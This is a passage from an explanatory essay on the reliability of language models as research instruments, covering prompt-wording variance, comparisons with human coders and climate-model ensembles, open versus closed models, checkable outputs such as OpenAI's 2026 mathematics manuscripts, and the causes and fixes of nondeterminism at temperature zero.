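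An invented example shows how separating the sources can improve a study. The political scientist wants to know how critical the press was in March, so she has the model rate every March article from 0 to 100 and averages the ratings. Rewording the prompt shifts this average with a variance of 9, and rerunning the same prompt shifts it with a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the typical shifts are 3 points and 2 points. She can do ten runs.

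If she uses W wordings and runs each of them R times, the variance of the error in her final average is 9/W + 4/(W × R). With ten runs in total, the second term is 0.4 however she divides them among wordings, but the first term shrinks only if she uses more wordings.

| Design | From wording | From reruns | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 10 runs | 9.0 | 0.4 | 9.4 | 3.1 points |
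| 2 wordings, 5 runs each | 4.5 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 2.2 points |
| 5 wordings, 2 runs each | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 points |
| 10 wordings, 1 run each | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 points |

With only one wording, her results would look much more precise than they are. She would estimate a typical error of about 0.6 points from the spread of the ten runs, when it is really 3.1. A thousand runs would make her estimate tiny, but the real error would still be 3.0.

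Ten wordings with one run each give the smallest error, but she couldn't tell whether two averages differed because of the wording or because of chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks, that a design with a single run "cannot compute its own noise floor". With two runs of each of five wordings, she can separate the two effects. The differences between paired runs give her the rerun variance of 4. The variance of the five wording averages should be about 11, because each average contains half of the rerun variance. Subtracting that 2 leaves a wording variance of 9.

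But five wordings give only a rough estimate. If the effects of wording follow a bell curve, an estimate of 9 is compatible with a true variance of about 2 to 89.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied this kind of analysis to real data, including matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing had three models judge 4,676 of these matches with five wordings each, and treated the average over all fifteen combinations as the true value. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but with 2,000 matches, an interval based on one judge and one wording did so only 78% of the time, because the extra matches narrowed it around that one combination's result.

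Wording can matter less than in the invented example. When three models judged the safety of 141 AI answers, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result and the wording for less than 0.5%. For MMLU, which needs no judge because it has an answer key, about 80% came from the choice of questions and 2.7% from the prompts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three families of prompts and also claims that prompts contributed little compared with other sources. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study before spending the main budget. In the safety data, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the same three judges cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

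### What the calculation assumes

The formula in the invented example adds the two errors, which assumes that the size of one doesn't depend on the other. It also assumes that a wording shifts the March average by the same amount as any other month's. But if "hostile to the government" lowers the ratings of mild complaints and doesn't change those of furious editorials, the shift will depend on each month's mix of articles. Messing's model includes extra terms for such interactions, and estimating them requires a pilot that tests every wording on the same articles.

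The errors must also be independent. If all five wordings lead the model to miss sarcasm, averaging them won't help, and the spread between them won't reveal the problem. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and missed only 0.1% of the points they contained. Errors that mostly go one way don't cancel when averaged. The mistakes were also bunched together, with 46 of the 85 in three of the 13 questions. Ba and colleagues warn that judges in a panel of different models may also all agree for the same wrong reason.

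Finally, the wordings must be a random sample from a defined set. Messing requires all of them to have the same task, answer format and scoring method. He excluded one of his MMLU prompts because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the responses. Keeping it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. So a wording variance of 9, for example, means little unless the researcher says which prompts could have been in the sample.

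The set also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If she reports how critical the press was, her result needs to hold for any reasonable wording of the prompt, but rewording isn't a source of error when she reports only how the model responds to one exact prompt.

### Coders, Monte Carlo and climate models

Defenders of the noisy-instrument view often point to other variable tools that scientists accept, such as human coders. Social scientists expect two coders to disagree sometimes, so they have both label the same texts and report how often the labels match. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If the political scientist's model labels 400 of the 1,000 articles "critical" on each of two days and 70 labels change, the two runs agree 93% of the time. Chance would produce 52% agreement, so kappa is (0.93 −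 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.85.

Human raters often do no better than language models. In *Gestura* (2025), a study of software that interprets gestures, four people labelled the same 200 samples, and kappa for each pair ranged from 0.775 to 0.964. GPT-4o's kappa with the majority of the four was 0.982. This comparison slightly favours the model, because a majority vote removes individual slips and is therefore easier to agree with than one other person. A fairer comparison would also measure each person against the majority of the others. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) is more even-handed, running the same analysis of variance on two human raters and on seven AI raters.

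The comparison with coders justifies using the same checks, but a second run of a model can't stand in for a second coder, because two people with different educations and politics are likely to make some different mistakes. Two runs of one model are more like the same person labelling an article twice, so the 0.85 should be compared with how well a coder agrees with herself. Lin gives an extreme example of confusing runs with people, in which researchers treat 1,000 answers from one model as answers from 1,000 independent participants and get confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

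Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random draws to estimate a quantity that is hard to calculate directly, is a closer match for the randomness of sampling. For example, one can estimate π by placing random points in a square and counting how many fall inside the largest circle that fits. With 10,000 points the typical error is about 0.016, and with a million it is about 0.0016. Two people who use different random numbers will get slightly different answers, which is acceptable as long as the difference is no larger than the theory predicts. Zhu's own simulations work this way. The released program uses different random numbers from those behind the published results, and rerunning it moves each result by at most about a third of its standard deviation.

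Averaging repeated runs of a language model works for the same reason. If the model gives an article a 0.6 chance of the label "critical", the share of runs with that label will approach 0.6 as the number of runs grows. A mathematician can prove that the average in the π example approaches π, but nobody can prove that 0.6 is the right number for the article. With more runs, the researcher can estimate the model's average answer more precisely, though the experts may still call the article "not critical".

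Climate models offer a precedent for giving up exact repetition. The Community Earth System Model has about 1.5 million lines of code. Two runs on the same machine with the same version and settings should give results identical to the last bit. But a new computer or compiler changes the rounding, and tiny differences grow quickly in a simulated atmosphere. Hammerling and Baker (2020), in *The Use of Large Ensembles in Climate-Model Consistency Testing*, say that identical results are infeasible in virtually all situations of practical interest. Scientists used to check a new machine by simulating about 400 years on it and asking a senior colleague whether the climate looked right.

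Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, replaced that judgment with a statistical test. They ran 151 one-year simulations on a trusted machine, changing only the starting air temperature by random amounts of around 10⁻¹⁴. The results show how much the simulated climate varies when nothing important has changed. To test a new setup, scientists run it several times and accept it if its results are statistically indistinguishable from the original runs. The test has caught real faults, including compiler bugs and errors in the physics code, according to *Finding the Root Causes of Statistical Inconsistency in Community Earth System Model Output*.

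The political scientist could borrow this method by labeling her articles 50 times, recording the range of monthly counts, and checking whether a colleague's count falls within it. But a noisier model widens the range and makes the test easier to pass, so a pass means little unless the range is narrow enough for her purpose. Climate scientists can also return to the trusted machine and the old code when something looks wrong, which the user of a hosted model often can't do. Passing the test shows only that the new setup agrees with the old one. Baker and colleagues leave aside whether a climate model matches the Earth, which scientists judge mainly by comparing simulations of the past with observations.

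### Uncertainty about the procedure itself

All these methods treat the tool as a fixed procedure with some random variation. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, objects that an instrument trained on data doesn't work this way. The designer of a traditional instrument decides in advance how a reading relates to the thing measured, usually based on physics, and treats departures from that relation as errors. A trained model gets this relation from its training data and from its developers' many choices, most of which the user never sees. Two models trained differently may therefore measure the same quantity in systematically different ways.

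She draws on a standard distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from variability that nobody can remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The label a model will give a borderline article on the next run is a matter of chance. But the researcher also doesn't know what rule the model uses to tell criticism from mere gloom, and she can't find out by running it a thousand more times. With a thermometer, she would know that she was measuring temperature and would ask how accurately. With a trained model, she is also uncertain about what she is measuring.

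Žliobaitė thinks this weakens the usual safeguards, though she still considers them essential. Calibration may describe a model's performance only on data like its test data. A failed replication may be hard to interpret, because two systems with the same specifications can differ in their training data or updates. A single confidence score can combine the effects of noise, a badly chosen model and an unfamiliar kind of text.

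The best reply starts from her concession that learned instruments move familiar kinds of uncertainty into the measuring process rather than introduce new ones. Metrology has never treated uncertainty as scatter alone. JCGM's Type B evaluations cover uncertainty that repeated readings can't reveal, and NIST's *Measurement Process Characterization* deals with bias and error budgets as well as repeatability. A defender of the noisy-instrument view can therefore agree that reruns miss the uncertainty she describes and still argue that researchers can estimate much of it.

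One way is to vary the model, which is the part of the procedure that nobody understands. Suppose five models from different developers rate the March coverage at 41, 44, 46, 47 and 52. Their standard deviation is about 4 points, which roughly measures how much the answer depends on training choices that the researcher can't see. Messing's finding about judges matters because reruns of a single model would have completely missed the largest source of variation in his safety data.

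The five models may all make the same mistake, so the researcher also needs her 200 expert labels. With them she can test the whole procedure, including the parts she can't inspect, and correct her counts. Žliobaitė is right that such a check is valid only for the kind of data it uses, but a random sample of the articles under study meets that condition.

A defender can add that human coders are learned instruments too. Years of reading shape what a person counts as criticism, and nobody can inspect the rule she uses. Žliobaitė would probably answer, much as Marco Marelli's group did, that people can give reasons for their claims. That is a good reason for the political scientist to take responsibility for the graph, but it doesn't show that the model's labels behind it are worse than a human coder's.

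Her objection is harder to answer when there is nothing to check the model against. A researcher who asks for the themes in fifty interviews with elderly people can run the prompt a hundred times and report how often each theme appears. If "loneliness" appears in 95 runs, the researcher knows that the model finds it consistently, but can't tell whether the people interviewed were lonely or the model tends to find loneliness in any conversation with elderly people.

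## The view that it depends on the copy used and on whether answers can be checked

The researcher with fifty interviews can ask the model to quote every passage in which someone describes being lonely, and then look the passages up in the transcripts. If they are there and are about loneliness, it hardly matters whether another run would have found the same ones. But if she only reports how often "loneliness" came up in a hundred runs, she is relying on the model, and a colleague who wants to repeat the count next year will need the same model.

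Some people think a language model can serve as an instrument only if the researcher controls a fixed copy of it. Others think repeatability matters only when the output itself is the evidence, so inconsistent output does no harm if someone checks each answer. The two positions are compatible, and some researchers hold both.

### A fixed copy

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, make a detailed case for a fixed copy. They contrast open-weight models with closed models, such as ChatGPT in a browser, which turn input text into output text by a hidden procedure. They write mainly about research on language models themselves, such as a test of how well a model does arithmetic. The political scientist is studying newspapers, but her calibration is also a claim about a model. When she says that experts agree with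 75% of its "critical" labels, she expects this to hold for labels nobody has checked.

Any such claim assumes that the model's name still refers to the same system. Michaelov and colleagues call the threat to this assumption the versioning problem. An unannounced update may reach some users before others. GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the default version could change with each release. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two colleagues who type the same prompt on the same day may be using slightly different systems. Even a stable model can't be used for replication once the company withdraws it, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3 models.

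A closed model is also usually wrapped in other software. The company may put hidden instructions before the user's prompt, filter the answer or let the model search the web, and an outsider can't tell which part produced a given behaviour.

Providers of closed models also withhold information that some tests need. Michaelov and colleagues give an example of testing whether a model can tell physically possible events from impossible ones. A camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. The researcher checks whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", which can't be done by a user who sees only the model's top choice. Some services return the probability of the answer they gave, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current closed model that lets users look up the probability of any word they choose.

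They conclude that the right kind of model depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

| Aim of the study | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Produce solutions that someone can verify | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version is fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if the version is fixed and the surrounding software is known | Enough |
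| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only if the provider also supplies the missing information | Enough |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

A company could solve the versioning problem without publishing its model. It would have to let users request an exact version, keep old versions available long enough for others to repeat the work, and give users good reason to trust that it was doing both. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all this. Researchers can still record the date and the approximate version, but this mainly helps later readers know when not to expect the same behaviour.

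With an open-weight model, a researcher can run a known set of parameters for as long as she has the file. She has to keep it because the developer may replace it or take it down. Michaelov and colleagues advise her to record where and when she downloaded it and, if she has the resources, to store a copy that she could share where the licence allows. Different hardware and software can still change the answers. If she tests the model on a published benchmark, she may not know whether the test questions were in its training data.

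Researchers were arguing for open models soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science*, Spirling (2023) asked how anyone replicating a study could know that the training data would be the same, or that the technology would still be supported. In a longer extract in P2P Foundation's *Open Source Large Language Models*, he admitted that closed models are convenient. He expected researchers to move to open ones anyway, as most of his colleagues had moved from commercial statistics programs to R and Python.

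Others disagreed mainly about how strict the rule should be. In *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* (2024), Ollion, Shen and colleagues discussed the models' merits as well as their limits. In *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification* (2024), Palmer, Smith and Spirling put the burden of proof on the researcher who chooses a closed model. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (2026), McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues ask psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise their reporting. Anna Rogers proposed, more narrowly, that nobody should have to compare their work with a model that isn't open and reasonably reproducible, as quoted by Willison in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. Michaelov and colleagues are stricter than Rogers and think reviewers may reject a paper that draws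 conclusions from a closed model without dealing with these problems.

### Accuracy and convenience

A closed model may label the articles better, but Michaelov and colleagues argue that a reported score is not a good enough reason to choose one, because the system that was scored may have changed since. This argument holds for someone who picks a model from a published ranking, but it is weaker for the political scientist, who can test both models as they are now on her own 200 articles.

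Suppose the closed model matches the experts on 180 of the 200 articles and the open one on 172. They label 24 articles differently, and the closed model is right on 16 of those. That lead could easily be luck, since two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. Even if the lead is real, calibration corrects for the average effect of the errors, so the main drawback of the weaker model is a wider margin of uncertainty. The political scientist might reasonably accept that in order to use a model that a colleague can still run in five years.

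But she may not need a fixed copy. If the 200 labels she checks come from the same run as the other 800, the correction holds for the batch as a whole, even if the company changed the model halfway through. The monthly trend is less safe, because if she submitted the articles in date order, a new version partway through could look like a change in the press. She should therefore shuffle them first. Version changes become a serious problem when she wants to apply the same error rates to next year's articles, or when a colleague wants to repeat the labelling.

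Open models are also harder to use, because running a large one takes equipment and expertise that many researchers lack. Michaelov and colleagues note that companies will host open-weight models cheaply, and that the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used ones. They say that hosting resolves the versioning problem, but this seems too strong. The user knows which model she asked for, but the host chooses the hardware and software and may store the parameters with fewer digits to save memory. Michaelov and colleagues themselves say that all of these can change a model's behaviour.

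For some work, no model available to researchers is good enough. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems under the name First Proof. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, publicly available models could solve only two, while OpenAI's chief scientist said an internal model had probably solved at least five. Nobody outside the company could run that model or store a copy, but other people can check a proof without having the model that wrote it.

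### Answers that someone can check

Duede, who denied that scientists can trust deep learning in the way they trust instruments, proposed a different role for it in a 2023 article on opacity in scientific discovery. As Rathkopf (2025) describes the position in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, AI is a tool for discovery but does not provide justification. On this view, a model narrows down the hypotheses worth testing, and scientists have reason to believe one only after they have tested it.

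Suppose a chemist asks a language model for molecules that might kill a certain bacterium. She makes one of them and adds it to a dish, and the bacteria die while those in an untreated dish live. Her evidence that the molecule works comes from the dishes, so it still holds if the same prompt gives a different molecule tomorrow. Likewise, a valid proof remains valid even if the model needed a thousand attempts to find it, or if the company has since deleted the model. Only the check has to be repeatable, which means another chemist who tries the molecule should see the bacteria die too.

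The number of attempts the model needed can still matter if the check makes mistakes. Suppose the chemist tests 1,000 suggested molecules, of which five work. Her quick test catches all five but also passes 1% of the useless ones, so about 15 molecules pass and ten of them are useless. If she publishes only one of the 15, readers will see that it passed a test with a 1% false-positive rate, even though it is probably useless. An independent second test of the 15 would remove nearly all the useless ones.

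Rathkopf thinks Duede separates discovery from justification too sharply, because people act on a model's outputs before anyone has tested them. For example, the weather model GenCast supplies forecasts to OpenSnow, a service that backcountry skiers use to plan their day. The skiers have to decide before they can see whether the forecast was right.

He argues that scientists can rely on such outputs if they can predict where errors are likely. The dangerous errors, which he calls corrosive hallucinations, are false outputs that change a conclusion and that no known method can anticipate. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and how they interact with other molecules, can produce a neat structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. Its developers reduced this risk by also training it on structures predicted by an older version, which usually shows such stretches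 as long, loose loops. They also trained the program to estimate how far each part of its prediction is likely to be from the truth, so biologists know which parts to distrust.

GenCast produces many forecasts from different random seeds. If the forecasts agree, meteorologists can be more confident in them. To find out how much more, they divide the spread of the forecasts by the typical error of their average. If forecasts typically differ from their average by 2 degrees, and the average is typically wrong by 2 degrees, the ratio is 1 and the spread is a good guide to the error. Rathkopf reports that GenCast's ratio stayed close to 1 for forecasts over a range of periods.

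So variation between runs can be useful once someone has compared it with what actually happened. The political scientist could similarly check whether the experts disagree with the model more often on articles whose labels change between runs. This wouldn't reveal mistakes the model makes on every run.

Rathkopf thinks errors are easier to anticipate in classification than in complex outputs such as molecular structures. A researcher can darken a set of X-rays and check whether a program still classifies them correctly. The political scientist could similarly rewrite plain criticism as sarcasm. Rathkopf leaves open whether general-purpose models will ever be as reliable as specialised ones like AlphaFold. He sets pure mathematics aside because he thinks it raises different questions.

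### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, that an unreleased model had largely written. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. It did not release the prompts or name the model, so nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the work. But if repeatability matters only when the output is the evidence, other mathematicians can assess the results by checking the proofs, without rerunning the model.

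Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites OpenAI's repository as showing that about 42% of the main results have one. Anyone can rerun these checks and should get the same result. Mathematicians still have to read the formal statement, because Lean verifies that statement but not whether it matches the conjecture in the title, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains.

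Errors turned up within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It withdrew the three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the problem, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

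Proofs without a Lean version need human readers, who are in short supply. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified in Lean. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A proof that people could check in principle may therefore go unchecked for a long time.

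Earlier results give good reason not to assume that the unchecked proofs are correct. OpenAI claimed six solutions to the February First Proof problems, then withdrew one. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven problems basically right on a second set of ten in June. The October model may well be better, but its unchecked proofs could still be wrong.

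OpenAI had been more cautious in August, when it published ten results, all with Lean proofs. It took responsibility for the results' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. After the October release, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. The company says there are thousands of them.

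These failures don't count against a proof that Lean has verified. But a reader needs to know about them to estimate how often the model solves an open problem, or to decide how far to trust an unverified proof. In the second case, the reader would also want to know how many wrong proofs the same procedure had produced. Dividing the number of published results by 4,000 wouldn't give a success rate, because OpenAI chose which results to publish.

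### Labels in bulk

Anyone can check one of the political scientist's labels by reading the article, but this takes as long as labelling it by hand, and she used the model to avoid reading 1,000 articles. A proof, by contrast, may take years to find but far less time to check.

She can do some of the checks faster by asking the model to quote the sentence that criticises the government. The quotation will often be enough to confirm that an article is critical. This doesn't work for articles labelled "not critical", since she has to read the whole article to confirm that it contains no criticism.

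So she checks a sample, from which she can estimate how often the labels are wrong but not which of the other 800 labels are wrong. For those articles she relies on the labels as evidence, so she is using the model as an instrument. The same is true of an examiner who has a model score 10,000 essays and rereads 100 of them.

Choosing among runs is also riskier for labels than for proofs. A mathematician who makes fifty attempts and keeps the one that passes Lean has a proof. But if a political scientist tries fifty prompts and keeps the one that shows a rise in criticism before the election, the rise may only be a result of the prompt chosen, because no independent check has confirmed it.

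### What would decide between the three views

Someone who accepts both conditions would let the chemist and the mathematician use any model, but would want the political scientist to keep a copy of the model she uses. People who reject language models as instruments would say a stored copy isn't enough, and defenders of the noisy-instrument view would say she can often manage without one. This dispute is partly philosophical, but much of it depends on evidence.

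If users can remove the variation between runs on their own machines, the complaint that language models are inconsistent is much weaker for stored copies. Rewording a prompt may expose noise or change the question, and averaging over several wordings makes sense only if they all mean the same thing.

The case for a fixed copy would be weaker if users of a closed model could reliably detect when it had changed. They could then recalibrate after each change, though they still couldn't go back to a version the company had withdrawn.

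The last question is how often this variation changes a study's findings, and whether correction with expert labels fixes the resulting errors. If findings rarely change, or can be corrected this way, researchers can treat most models as noisy instruments. If corrected findings still vary between runs or prompts, sceptics have a strong case against using language models for bulk labelling, even if the same models produce valid proofs.

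## Whether run-to-run variation can be removed

Suppose the political scientist downloads an open-weight model, sets the temperature to 0 and sends it her 1,000 articles twice. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but a few labels may still differ between the runs. People who reject language models as instruments can take this as proof that nobody really controls the tool. Others think the remaining variation is an engineering problem that better software can fix, which would also answer the objection.

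For some time researchers didn't know why outputs varied from run to run. According to *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023), the programs ChatGPT wrote still varied at temperature 0, and different people blamed rounding, unreliable graphics processors and the design of the model.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. On some tasks, a model's best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points. When shown a few worked examples first, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of questions about following directions, but to only 50% of college mathematics questions. The full text of its responses varied across the ten runs on every mathematics question. Models that wrote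 longer answers were generally less consistent.

Atil and colleagues used hosted models, so they could only guess why results varied between runs. When they also ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, its results were deterministic.

### From server load to a different answer

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example using 1e20, which is 1 followed by twenty zeros. A computer calculates (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 as 0, because the sum in parentheses has too many digits to store and the 0.1 is lost. It calculates 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) as 0.1, because the large numbers cancel first.

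The same thing happens with ordinary numbers if we round each result to three significant digits. If we add 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,004 again, which also rounds to 1,000. If we add the two fours first, we get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A model's scores come from an enormous number of such additions, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among many small cores. The software that runs language models almost never adds the partial results in the order the cores finish, and when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. The company therefore rejected a popular theory that finishing order makes the rounding random.

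The batch, the group of requests that the GPU processes together, changes from run to run. Programs called kernels carry out the model's calculations, and many of them divide up sums differently depending on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can handle the whole sum for one request. In a small batch, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the pieces. Each method is repeatable, but the two can give slightly different results because they round differently.

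A company's server processes requests in larger batches when more people are using it. It always gives the same output for the same set of requests, but the variation looks random to each user. Outputs can also vary on the political scientist's own machine, because it processes her articles in batches and small differences in timing can change which articles are grouped together.

Rounding can reverse a near-tie. Many models use a number format called BF16, which can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. Suppose that in a small batch the scores for "critical" and "not" are 20.07 and 20.05. They round to 20.125 and 20.000, so greedy decoding picks "critical". If each score shifts by 0.02 in a larger batch, to 20.05 and 20.07, they round the other way and greedy decoding picks "not". Rounding also exaggerates the model's preference, because it widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.125,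 which corresponds to probabilities of about 53% and 47%.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, describe a model that answered the same question twice, with identical text up to a certain word. At that point, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in one run, and 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have" in the other. The first run's probabilities differ by a factor of 1.133, almost exactly what a score gap of 0.125 produces, so a single rounding step could explain the difference between the runs. The model produced a different word in each run, then continued each answer from its own text.

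### The Thinking Machines Lab experiment

Thinking Machines Lab sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct. The answers then diverged further at later tokens.

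The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant versions, which divide each sum in the same way whatever the size of the batch. For example, an ordinary kernel might split 1,000 items into four groups of 250 to keep four cores busy, and use a different number of groups when the load changes. The new kernel has a fixed group size of 256, so it always splits 1,000 items into three groups of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

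The batch-invariant software was also slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvements.

The company changed only how the software did its arithmetic, and the variation at temperature 0 disappeared. This is strong evidence that the variation was an avoidable result of how the software was built, at least for that model on that equipment.

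### Precision and hardware

Another approach is to compute with more digits, which makes rounding errors too small to reverse most near-ties between tokens. Yuan and colleagues compared BF16, which has 7 bits for the digits of a number, with FP16, which has 10, and FP32, which has 23. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which covered every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

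The effect was largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, on the AIME'24 mathematics test. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points with BF16 and zero with FP32. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the BF16 standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On the larger MATH500 test, the model's standard deviation was 1.04 points with BF16 and 0.12 with FP32.

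The text of the answers varied much more than the scores. On MATH500, more than 90% of the BF16 answers differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% of the FP32 answers. But FP32 takes twice the memory and twice the time. Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores the model in BF16 and converts each part to FP32 just before using it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

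Yuan and colleagues wrote that the order of additions depends on how the GPU schedules its work. Thinking Machines Lab quoted that passage as an example of the theory it rejected. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues don't depend on that theory, however, because changing the batch size or the hardware can also change the order.

Extra digits make reversals rare, even between different machines. Batch-invariant kernels can eliminate them, but only on the same kind of machine. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes such kernels as still dependent on the GPU's design. In metrology's terms, the kernels give the political scientist repeatability but don't guarantee reproducibility, because some labels may still change if a colleague at another university runs the same file on a different type of GPU.

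### Deterministic modes and what they cost

Researchers who run open-weight models often use vLLM or SGLang, free programs that now each have a deterministic mode users can turn on with one setting. SGLang's developers announced theirs in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In one of their tests, 50 trials gave up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and one in the deterministic mode. vLLM's mode is still in beta, according to its *Batch Invariance* documentation.

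Independent tests suggest that these modes work well for some models but not others. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) changed four things that shouldn't affect the result: which requests shared a batch, how the software divided up a long prompt, whether the model had written a passage itself or received it as input, and whether the software reused stored computation from an earlier request. They compared the model's next-token scores bit for bit.

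On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons. SGLang's mode also matched in all of them with one of two optional components. With the other component, it matched in 3 of the 384 comparisons between text the model had written and the same text given to it as input. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs had mismatches in all four tests. vLLM's list of tested models includes a version of Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3.

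A mismatch in this test means that at least one score changed slightly, which usually wouldn't change a label. Still, the political scientist shouldn't assume that turning on the setting is enough. She could check by labeling a few hundred articles one at a time and then again in mixed batches. Qin and colleagues also built their own program, Vosti, and proved that batching can't affect its scores, given some assumptions about the underlying software. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

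Estimates of the slowdown vary widely with the equipment and the load. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested both modes and their own method on larger models running on four GPUs. Their method keeps the fast kernels but stops the software from switching between them when the batch changes.

| Method | Measured by | Test | Time compared with the normal mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels | Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short answers, one GPU | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
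| SGLang's mode | LMSYS | 256 requests, one GPU | mostly 1.25 to 1.45 times |
| SGLang's mode | Xin and colleagues | Two larger models, four GPUs, several loads | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
| vLLM's mode | Xin and colleagues | Two larger models, four GPUs, several loads | 2.8 to 10.3 times |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues | Two larger models, four GPUs, several loads | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

Some of the highest figures come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could handle them, so a queue built up. Detent's low figures depend on tuning it for the expected traffic.

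For the political scientist, none of these slowdowns matters much. If labelling her articles normally takes ten minutes, a tenfold slowdown makes it less than two hours. A company with millions of users has more reason to avoid deterministic modes. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test where one user's request for a deterministic answer forced the whole batch through slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why people mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification. Newer methods are reducing the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026), which controls the shape of the batches and keeps the ordinary kernels, reports 15 to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods.

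### Commercial models and their missing settings

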